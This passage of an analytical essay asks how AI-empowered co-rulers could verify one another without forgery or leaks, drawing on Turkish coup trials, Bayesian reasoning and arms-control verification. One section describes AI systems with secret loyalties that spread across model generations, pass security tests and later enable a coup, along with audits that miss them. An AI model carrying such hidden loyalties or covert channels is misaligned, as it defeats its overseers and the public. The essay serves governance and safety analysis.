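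The digital files made this worrying seminar look like a detailed plot. Lodrina Cherne, a forensic examiner who worked on the case, told Bostonia that the evidence had looked damning at first. Her firm, Arsenal Consulting, produced a *Preliminary Report* (2012) commissioned by a lawyer for Çetin Doğan, the general who had commanded the First Army. The *Preliminary Report* found forged dates on at least 76 documents on two of the CDs. Of these, 67 had last-saved dates in 2002 or 2003 but contained references to Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. The other nine contained code from a file format introduced with the same software. Both CDs had creation dates in March 2003 but could not have been made before mid-2006.

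Arsenal finished this report six months before the convictions. The trial court accepted that the files contained anachronisms but, as the Yargıtay recounts, suggested that the defendants might have updated some files later and might have put other errors in deliberately in case they ever stood trial. Plotters could do that, but if a court treats every error as a plotter's trick, no error can persuade it that someone else forged the files.

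In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had been unfair, partly because the judges had accepted all the prosecution's expert reports and none of the defence's. A new court acquitted all 236 defendants in the main retrial on 31 March 2015, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015) reports that another 62 acquittals followed a week later. Most of the 236 had spent three to five years in jail, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey justice and institutions sledgehammered* (2015).

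The retrial judges found that the two CDs "were created as fakes" and strongly suspected the rest of the digital evidence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Turkey’s landmark coup case was fake*. Someone had secretly taken a general's notebook from his headquarters and used a machine to copy his lettering onto the discs. Someone had also altered a genuine document, written before the government came to power, to look as though an officer had written it afterwards.

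It is still unclear who did this. The retrial court could not identify the people who took the notebook. The government supported the original trial but later blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric based in the United States, whose movement denies it. *Turkey’s top court sentences 3 former judges in controversial coup trial*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an outlet run by Turkish exiles, reports that each of the judges was sentenced to almost 13 months for abuse of office in the case. Al-Monitor describes the affair as a scheme by the ruling party and its allies to stop the army from intervening in politics.

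The acquittals didn't settle whether the seminar had been part of a coup plot. The retrial judges thought some speakers had gone too far but found no agreement to stage a coup. In 2021 the Yargıtay overturned seven acquittals because it considered the talk at the seminar enough to prove a conspiracy, even without the disputed files. It also warned against letting investigators' misconduct hide what the officers had done. In April 2025 it upheld prison terms for six of the seven, the other having died, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers*. Turkish courts took fifteen years to rule on a case that mixed a real meeting with forged files, and critics still dispute the result.

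The forgers relied heavily on real material, taking a date and a cast of officers from the seminar and a general's handwriting from the notebook. A monitoring archive would contain all of this for every co-ruler, along with his voice and daily habits, so anyone who could read it could use it to make forgeries. Investigators could also check a suspicious file against the archive's record of what the rulers did that week. But a forger with the same access could check it first and correct his mistakes, and an AI system helping him would be unlikely to overlook a typeface newer than the document's supposed date.

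Planting evidence on a victim's computer can be just as effective. Barış Pehlivan, a Turkish journalist, spent 19 months in jail after police found incriminating documents on his work computer. IBTimes UK's *Turkish journalist Baris Pehlivan jailed for terrorism was framed by hackers* reports that Arsenal Consulting concluded that, days before his arrest, someone had removed the hard drive, copied the files onto it and put it back. Arsenal's *Turkish Journalists Acquitted After Six Years on Trial* (2017) reports that a court acquitted the 13 remaining defendants in April 2017. A fourteenth, a former senior intelligence officer, had died in custody. Co-rulers might have even less chance to correct such a mistake.

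### ByLock and the innocent users

A plotter can also protect himself by making others look guilty. After a failed coup in July 2016, which the government blamed on Gülen, Turkish prosecutors treated use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock as evidence of belonging to his movement. Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017) reported that the authorities had identified 215,000 users and were investigating more than 23,000. DW's *Turkey to review over 10,000 arrested coup suspects* (2017) reported that the authorities had detained about 23,000.

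In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara announced that other software had directed 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. Some of these people had only downloaded apps for music or religious knowledge. The prosecutors blamed Gülen's followers, who they said wanted to hide the real users among innocent ones. *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017), in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, adds that the chief prosecutor named a former employee of the state research council as the developer and said he had apparently fled. The prosecutor planned to ask for the release of about 1,000 people if no other evidence linked them to the movement. His account of who was responsible comes from one side of a bitter conflict, but even the prosecution accepted that thousands of the recorded connections to ByLock were misleading.

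Costa could do something similar. Suppose 90% of plotters but only 1% of loyal colleagues contact a certain server. If Adler initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Costa is plotting, learning that Costa has contacted the server raises his estimate to 83%. Costa can weaken this evidence without hiding his own contact, by secretly arranging for half of all loyal colleagues to contact the server too. The same discovery would then raise Adler's estimate only to 8.7%.

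People accused on the basis of ByLock data also had trouble checking it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerns a teacher sentenced to six years and three months in prison, mainly for using the app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained the data from a server in Lithuania. Yalçınkaya's name was on a list of 129,862 subscribers, but the police had found none of his messages. He complained that he couldn't check whether anyone had altered the data, and that three user lists from the agency didn't match. One police report dated his first identifiable connection to October 2015, but a later expert report found 380 connections, none after January 2015. The appeal court refused his request for a new report from three experts.

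In its *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Turkish courts had not properly addressed the integrity of the data. It considered the problem systemic and had about 8,500 similar applications waiting. The judgment put the number of users the authorities had identified at around 100,000, less than half the 2017 figure. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports a later ruling in favour of 239 more people.

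None of this proves that the intelligence agency invented anything. But if Costa produced a list of Brandt's secret contacts and kept the raw data to himself, Brandt would be in much the same position as Yalçınkaya, and Adler would have to decide whom to believe.

### Advisers with secret loyalties

If Costa could alter the AI system that interprets the data for Adler, he wouldn't need to alter the data. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, because it would appear to put the law and the public good first while working for a few people. They expect the main danger to come from leaders of AI projects, especially those who have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them. Such a leader could have these systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after that,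 without any other human knowing. The loyalty might eventually reach military systems, which could pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

An adviser could do a lot of harm with much less advanced AI than this scenario assumes, because it wouldn't have to invent a plot. If the evidence supports a 5% chance that Brandt is plotting, and Adler strikes once the chance reaches 6.7%, the adviser only has to report 7%. Adler will never have enough comparable cases to notice the error.

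Asking a second adviser may not help either. If Adler's, Brandt's and Costa's advisers all derive from one model trained in Costa's data centres, a single hidden loyalty could affect all three. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation but add almost no evidence. Forethought recommends that governments obtain AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers audit their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties.

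It is uncertain how well such audits would work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) suggests that audits of a model's outward behaviour can miss sufficiently narrow loyalties, and that models nobody has tampered with sometimes give answers that look loyal too. Some evidence suggests that models are bad at hiding things. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models told not to reveal a secret word left detectable traces of it in their writing. But a single word is a much simpler secret than a loyalty that may stay inactive for years. A system may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

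A false alarm would also be dangerous. If an audit wrongly found that Adler's adviser was loyal to Costa, Adler would probably conclude that Costa had been preparing to move against him, and he would lose the adviser he might have asked whether that was likely.

### Forged recordings and disbelieved ones

AI can also produce synthetic audio and video of things that never happened. Suppose Adler hears a recording in which Brandt orders his arrest. He had thought there was a 5% chance that Brandt was plotting, and that if so, there was a 30% chance of catching him on tape. Someone might also forge such a recording, whether or not Brandt was plotting. What Adler should do depends on how likely he thinks that is:

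| Chance that someone forges such a recording | Suspicion after hearing one | With a strike threshold of 33% | With a strike threshold of 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | Strikes | Strikes |
| 2% | 45% | Strikes | Strikes |
| 10% | 16% | Keeps the peace | Strikes |
| 50% | 6.4% | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |

When forgeries are very rare, Adler can trust the recording. With the higher threshold, he strikes if the chance of a forgery is 2%, even though Brandt is more likely loyal than not. At 10% he does not strike, but he would also ignore a genuine recording of a plot. With the lower threshold, he keeps striking until the chance of a forgery reaches about 46%.

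Software that detects forgeries would help, but perhaps not for long. Suppose the chance of a forgery is 10%, and Adler has a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. A recording that passes should raise his suspicion to 59%. But if Costa has the same detector, he can keep generating recordings until one passes. If he always succeeds, a recording that passes should raise Adler's suspicion only to 15%, slightly less than if Adler had no detector. A detector's success against known fakes is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work against a ruler who can practise on it. Adler might do no better by listening himself, since a forger with access to the monitoring archive would have years of Brandt's speech to copy.

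Because forgery is possible, guilty people can also dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend". Podgorny laughed off the warning about the 1964 plot. If AI forgery had existed then and Khrushchev had played him a recording of the plotters' calls, Podgorny could have said that a computer made it, and Khrushchev might well have been glad to accept that.

The possibility of forgery also hurts honest rulers. Suppose Adler will strike if his suspicion of Brandt exceeds 6.7%. It has reached 20% when Brandt hands over logs showing that he rejected his deputy's plan. If 80% of loyal colleagues could produce such logs but only 2% of plotters could forge them, Adler's suspicion should fall to 0.6%, and he should keep the peace. If half of all plotters could forge them, his suspicion falls only to 13.5%, and he strikes even though Brandt's logs are true.

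## Can monitoring be made trustworthy without revealing too much?

Brandt's true logs could not save him because Adler thought half of all plotters could have forged them. Arms control engineers have worked on this problem for decades and now have good ways to stop a rival from altering data. They can also check a few narrow facts about a weapon without learning how it works, but they have no comparable way to check what a ruler intends.

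### A sensor on a rival's soil

*Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes the fears each side would have if the United States buried seismometers in the Soviet Union to detect secret nuclear tests. The Americans would worry that the Soviets might replace the readings with harmless ones, and the Soviets would worry that the devices might also send intelligence back to the United States. Encrypting the readings would worsen the Soviets' fear, because they couldn't read what was leaving their country.

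Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on a way to satisfy both sides. Everyone can read the data, but only the sensor can produce it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the method, and *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the hardware. It works roughly like this:

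1. Both sides seal the sensor in a steel tube and bury it in a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig it out would probably shake the seismometer, which would record the attempt.
2. The sealed sensor creates two mathematically related keys. The signing key never leaves the tube, and both governments receive the checking key.
3. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading and scrambles the result with the signing key.
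4. The host unscrambles the message with the checking key and confirms that it contains only the reading and the pattern, then passes it on.
5. The monitoring country unscrambles it too. If the pattern is there, the message came from the sensor and nobody has changed it.

In Simmons's example, a message has 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. A forger without the signing key can only guess, and would produce an acceptable message about once in 65,536 attempts.

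The sensor has to create its own signing keys. Otherwise, a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected with the key. The builder could also hide extra functions in the sensor. One remedy is to supply several copies and let the other side take some apart. If Adler delivered ten sensors, one of them rigged, and Brandt dismantled nine at random, the rigged one would escape inspection 10% of the time.

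By 1988 Simmons thought the technical problem was solved. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he proposed chaining several authentication channels so that each participant has to trust only the part he supplied. Nobody could forge a message undetected unless all the participants conspired. If each of the three co-rulers put his own signing unit in a sensor at Brandt's depot, Adler and Costa could not fake a reading to frame Brandt, because they would need Brandt's unit.

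### Messages inside signatures

Simmons also found that a signature can carry a secret message through what he called a subliminal channel. If two scrambled versions of a reading both unscramble correctly, the host can check whichever one he gets and find nothing wrong, but the receiver learns one extra bit from which version arrived.

The discovery came out of a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each would have reported only whether a missile was there. But ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so a device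 could try about a thousand of them until ten agreed bits of the signature spelled out the silo's number. The Soviet Union would then have known which silos to target.

Some of the history is doubtful. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's suspicion that Simmons confused the Minuteman with a different missile. It also says the National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent, and that the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. The weakness is real, though, and the usual remedy is a signature method that leaves the signer no random choices.

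A very small leak could endanger a co-ruler. If the capital is a square ten kilometres across, it contains 100 million square metres, and 27 bits can specify any one of them. A sensor in Brandt's residence that secretly sent one bit a minute could reveal his position to the nearest metre in 27 minutes.

Authentication also can't show that a sensor was recording the right thing. Simmons's 1988 paper assumes that the sensor works and deals only with what happens to the data afterwards. A signed video of forty parked robots proves only that the camera recorded that video. Brandt could have hung a photograph in front of the lens, included empty shells among the forty, or kept another twenty robots in a garage with no camera.

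### Three rulers and one liar

Even when every sensor works, a ruler who passes on reports can give different colleagues different versions. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this problem in computer systems, where a faulty component may send conflicting information to the others (*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, 1982). They imagined generals who had to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of the generals were traitors.

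Suppose Costa tells Adler that all is quiet and tells Brandt that an attack has begun. Brandt then tells Adler that Costa reported an attack. Adler can't tell whether Costa gave them different reports or Brandt is lying about what he heard. If Adler always believes Costa, a dishonest Costa can make two honest men act on opposite reports. If he believes Brandt instead, a dishonest Brandt can overrule an honest Costa. No procedure for exchanging unsigned reports solves this for three parties when one of them may lie.

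A fourth party would solve the problem. Suppose Dorn joins the government, and everyone tells the others what Costa told him. If Costa is honest and Brandt lies, Adler has two reports of quiet and one of an attack, so he goes with the majority. If Costa is the liar, the other three are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they at least reach the same conclusion. Lamport and colleagues prove that unsigned reports can secure agreement despite m liars only if there are at least 3m + 1 parties, which means four parties for one liar and seven for two. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce the number of parties needed.

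Signatures remove this limit, so the procedure works with any number of liars. If Costa has to sign his reports, Brandt can show Adler the signed report of an attack, and Adler can compare it with his own signed report that all is quiet. Only Costa could have signed both, so Adler and Brandt know that he lied.

But it assumes that honest parties' messages get through and that everyone notices when one is missing. Costa runs the network, so he could block the message in which Brandt shows Adler the evidence. Adler and Brandt would need a line that doesn't pass through his equipment, even just a cable between their offices. They would also have to keep their signing keys out of his data centres, or he could sign as either of them.

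A signed report can also be false. If Costa tells both men the same lie, they will find no contradiction. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their method only makes everyone use the same value, and that an important reading should come from several separate instruments. Adler and Costa could each put a sensor at Brandt's depot, so that a false reading would have to appear on both to go unnoticed. The common record might still be wrong, but co-rulers need one if they want to use shared readings to clear up misunderstandings.

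### Answering one question at a time

Even an authentic, consistent feed can show everyone where Brandt sleeps. To avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, the rulers could use devices that check one agreed fact and reveal as little else as possible.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed American inspectors to monitor a Soviet missile factory from its gate, without needing to see the production line. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Inspectors could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and use X-ray equipment to examine part of a missile inside its canister. UNIDIR's *Coming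 to Terms with Security* (2003) also lists data exchanges and restrictions on missile locations among the treaty's measures.

Brandt could accept a similar gate at his robot depot. A scanner could show the other two whether a departing robot carried a heavy weapon without revealing his guard rota. He would have to agree to use no other exit, and the others would need a way to check that none existed. The gate would not detect an attack program, because he could send it out over a cable.

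When even a partial image would reveal too much, engineers can put an information barrier around the measurement, so that the device collects sensitive data but shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that such a device has to pass two checks. The host must confirm that it leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must confirm that the whole instrument measures what it is supposed to (authentication). These checks conflict because whoever was last alone with the device could have changed it.

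Both examinations get harder as the device gets more complicated. A modern chip has millions of parts, many of them too small for an X-ray to show. Some researchers have therefore proposed running information barriers on computers from the 1980s.

### Comparing two warheads without looking at either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret. They used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their example uses marbles. Suppose Brandt wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without saying how many. He fills ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Adler picks nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, he can be fairly confident about the tenth, since he would have missed a single rigged pair only one time in ten. Brandt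 then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If both buckets now hold 5,312 marbles, the bags held the same number, but Adler can't tell how many of the 5,312 came from a bag.

An inspector has one warhead that he trusts, perhaps because he chose it at random from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether another is identical. In the method Glaser (2015) described in a talk at Los Alamos, the host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with the negative of the trusted warhead's image. The inspector then decides at random which set goes behind which object. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead, its image fills in the negative and leaves a flat grey picture. A host with a fake could load one set to match it, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the wrong object. The fake therefore has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance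 of passing five.

In the 2012 simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, gave the full proposal and suggested the same idea could allow comparisons of personal or confidential data. Researchers at Princeton later demonstrated their method with real detectors, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). But no treaty required such a device, and in April 2015 APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* had reported little progress since the *Nature* paper and little need for it.

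A group at MIT developed a different method, which hides a warhead's properties behind a physical filter instead of software. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a system in which the inspector could learn at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the filter. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, removed all digital electronics from the measurement. Their device has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. It counts neutrons in two agreed energy ranges and shows the total on a row of lights. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

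These devices are not yet ready to settle disputes between governments. Kowitt and colleagues point out that someone could insert a doctored component during manufacture or shipping, and that they haven't worked out how to certify the detector, power supply or cables. The trusted warhead is another weak point, because if the host supplied a fake at the start, all later comparisons would confirm that his other fakes matched it. For this reason, the 2019 paper describes joint custody of the trusted object as essential.

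### From warheads to AI command

Co-rulers could compare software much more easily. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can in practice find two files that give the same string. If all three rulers had approved a version of the program that controls Brandt's robots, a match between the approved hash and the hash of the running program would show that he hadn't changed it. Adler and Costa would need to examine the program once, before approving it, but they wouldn't have to watch Brandt use it.

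The approved program has the same weakness as the trusted warhead. If it contained a secret loyalty when the rulers approved it, any program that matched it perfectly would contain that loyalty too.

The rulers would also need to know that the hash came from the program actually running. Secure hardware tries to show this with a chip containing a signing key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip measures the program and signs the result, much like the buried seismometer. Researchers have proposed similar mechanisms for agreements between states on AI, since the most advanced systems depend on large numbers of specialised chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws lessons for such agreements from nuclear treaties. It recommends developing ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's other secrets. It also recommends building an incomplete verification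 system early, with legal powers to close the gaps quickly if governments later want to.

But Brandt's chips, unlike the seismometer set in concrete, sit in a building he controls. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, warn that a sophisticated adversary who can handle a device may well extract its secret key. The protection then fails completely, because he can sign whatever he likes. Security researchers have broken several generations of commercial secure processors, sometimes with cheap equipment, and manufacturers often don't promise protection against someone with physical access. A co-ruler has a state's engineers and years to work on the problem. If he succeeded, he would have good reason to keep quiet, and the other two might go on trusting the chips.

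Pierson and Robertson suggest relying where possible on information that many people hold and can compare, since keeping such information accurate is easier than keeping a key secret. A log of orders could work this way. Whenever Brandt gives his robots an order, his system could add a random number to it, compute the hash and send the hash to Adler and Costa. They couldn't work out the order from the hash, and the random number would stop them from testing guesses against it. In a dispute, Brandt could reveal that one order, and they could check it against the hash they had kept. Nobody could alter the order afterwards or move it to a different time. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) takes up related methods for warhead records.

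Brandt could still give an order and not log it. To prevent this, the robots would have to refuse any order without receipts from the other two rulers' systems. But then Adler and Costa could paralyse the robots by withholding receipts, perhaps just before attacking. A safer rule would let Brandt's robots defend his residence without receipts but not leave the grounds, though this would work only if everyone agreed where the grounds end.

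### Inspectors that give only a verdict

An AI inspector could answer more complicated questions than a scanner or a hash. It might read all of Brandt's orders and messages and tell the other rulers only whether he had broken an agreed rule. The AI would then be serving as an information barrier, with much greater capability than a simple device. It would also be much harder to check, because no one can rule out a hidden function in a large AI model by inspecting its parts the way they could X-ray 500 electronic components.

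A verdict can also reveal more than it seems to. If Adler could choose his own questions, he could ask whether Brandt was in the northern half of the capital, then in the western half of that area, and so on. Twenty-seven truthful yes-or-no answers would locate Brandt to the nearest metre. The rulers would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, as Kowitt and colleagues expect treaty negotiators to fix the energy ranges that inspectors can measure.

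Each of these devices depends on who builds it and who can disable it:

| Device | Who should build it | How a ruler could defeat it | What an alarm would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sensor at a depot | Any ruler, if the others can dismantle spare copies | Cut its power or block its view | Whether the robots left for repairs or an attack |
| Signed reports that all three compare | Each ruler builds his own signing device | Block the messages or steal a key | Whether an instrument failed or someone lied |
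| Scanner at the gate | The watchers, with the owner checking for leaks | Use another exit | What a rejected load was for |
| Software comparison | All three together, from simple parts | Run a second, undeclared system | Whether a change was a repair or a weapon |
| AI inspector | Several independent developers | Withhold data or corrupt the model | Why it reached its verdict |

### After the alarm

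An inspector that reveals very little protects Brandt until it reports that he has cheated. He then needs it to reveal more, because he can't explain away an alarm without knowing what caused it. Unless the rulers have agreed on what to do after an alarm, Adler has to choose between ignoring it and acting on it.

Testing again would help, but one clean result may not be enough. Suppose Adler thinks there is a 5% chance that Brandt has a banned attack program, and would take the program as proof of a plot. An AI inspector finds 95% of such programs and wrongly flags 1% of clean systems. An alarm raises Adler's estimate to 83%. If a second, independent test finds nothing, the estimate falls only to 20%, which is still above the lower strike threshold of 6.7%, so Adler would attack. A second clean test would bring the estimate down to 1.3%. An agreement could therefore require at least two new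 tests after an alarm, using inspectors built by different people so that they don't repeat the same mistake. This would work only if Adler could survive the wait for the results.

Even accurate data may not settle whether anyone has broken the rules. After the INF Treaty came into force, the United States learned that several Soviet allies had SS-23s, a missile the treaty banned. DeSutter (2009), a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, recalls that Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but the two sides could not resolve who "possessed" the missiles. She concludes that intrusive verification does little good if policymakers can't decide whether an activity is permitted. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), American officials often label their findings with terms such as "likely violation" because the evidence or the obligation is unclear.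 States can tolerate such findings for years, but a co-ruler might treat a "likely violation" as a reason to strike.

The rulers should also agree in advance how to interpret a dead feed. It may be a power cut or the start of a coup, and a ruler who has to guess will probably fear the worst. They could agree that all three send their forces back to base whenever the feed fails, and that any ruler may send a technician to the broken device. This rule would cause needless recalls if the network were unreliable, and it would give Costa a way to ground the others' forces. But a blackout would be less useful to an attacker, because he would have to explain why his own drones were still flying.

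### Who controls the neutral monitor?

The rulers might prefer to have a neutral body do the monitoring. Most states can't afford the satellites and analysts that the United States has, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that many have to rely on the organisations that carry out arms control agreements. It also distinguishes monitoring, which means collecting the data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a party has complied. A neutral body could collect the data for co-rulers and leave them to argue about compliance.

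However, a neutral monitor would still depend on the rulers it watches. A human inspector in the capital would need them to keep him safe, and any of them could threaten his family. In this government, an AI monitor would run on Costa's chips and draw power from Costa's grid. If the monitor could also lock weapons or disable a ruler's forces, anyone who captured it would effectively rule the country. Even if it could only send reports, a false alarm at the right moment could make Adler and Brandt fight each other.

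Centralising the data creates a weak point even when everyone trusts the people in charge. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), a Sandia security review of the monitoring network planned for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, warned that the network's data centre might be a single point of failure. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper from that year, recommended authenticating data at all critical stations. If the stations sign their own readings, a corrupt data centre can lose or delay them but can't change them undetected.

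Using several monitors would make the verdict more reliable but also make leaks more likely. Suppose each monitor has a 10% chance of secretly working for one of the rulers. Replacing a single monitor with three independent ones that decide by majority would cut the chance of a corrupt verdict from 10% to 2.8%, because at least two would have to be corrupt. But if each of them sees everything, the chance that at least one is leaking Brandt's secrets rises to 27%. Three copies of the same AI model running in three places would be worse still for Brandt, since they would share any hidden loyalty and give thieves more places to steal from.

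The rulers could reduce this conflict by giving each monitor only part of the data. One might count the robots at the depots, another compare software and a third check the order log. None of them could then locate Brandt, but they also couldn't check each other's findings.

They could also share control over the monitors. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a method for dividing a secret code among several commanders. For example, the code can be the point where a straight line crosses an axis, with each commander knowing one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two commanders can draw the line and find the code. With more dimensions, the method can require three commanders.

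The three co-rulers could each hold a key and require all three keys to change a monitor's software or shut it down permanently. Two of them then couldn't alter or disable the monitor without the third's consent, though the third could also block a repair. The keys wouldn't stop Costa from cutting the power, so the monitors would need backup batteries and a way to report when they were running on battery power.

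### Counting robots and reading minds

All these methods work better for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Volpe compared twenty-four military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and seeing more exposes other secrets when the technology is widespread. They found that states could often reach agreements on long-range ballistic missiles, which are distinctive and have few uses. States failed to reach agreements on almost every widespread technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including drones and cyber weapons.

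This is a problem for co-rulers, whose power would rest largely on drones and software. Adler might be able to let the others count his heaviest armed aircraft, but that count would miss small delivery drones, which could carry bombs with little alteration. The rulers might do better to put limits on bottlenecks, such as ammunition stores or the few systems that can issue orders to a whole fleet. A sensor at a store's door, or a log on the machine that orders must pass through, can cover thousands of weapons without following each one.

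Whether a ruler would accept even these limited checks still depends partly on politics. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recounted in 1985 that Moscow saw attempts to verify its military activities without disarmament as little different from espionage, while Washington considered promises to disarm empty without adequate controls. Adler and Brandt could avoid that argument by starting verification and disarmament together, with Adler grounding the first of his drones on the day the scanner at Brandt's depot began working.

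Forces and orders leave traces at a particular place and time, so two people can check the same trace and agree on it. A ruler's intention may leave no trace until he acts on it, and he can change it without anyone giving an order. Adler would therefore learn little about Brandt's intentions from even a perfect order log. If Adler thinks there is a 5% chance that Brandt is plotting, and 70% of plotters wouldn't yet have given any suspicious order, a clean log lowers his estimate only to 3.6%.

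If Brandt's robots obeyed only logged orders and needed an hour to arm, and the log contained no order to arm them, Adler would know that they couldn't attack him before he had time to respond, even if Brandt was plotting. Adler would need to see which orders were orders to arm, but Brandt could keep secret the purpose of those orders, the guards' routes and his own whereabouts.
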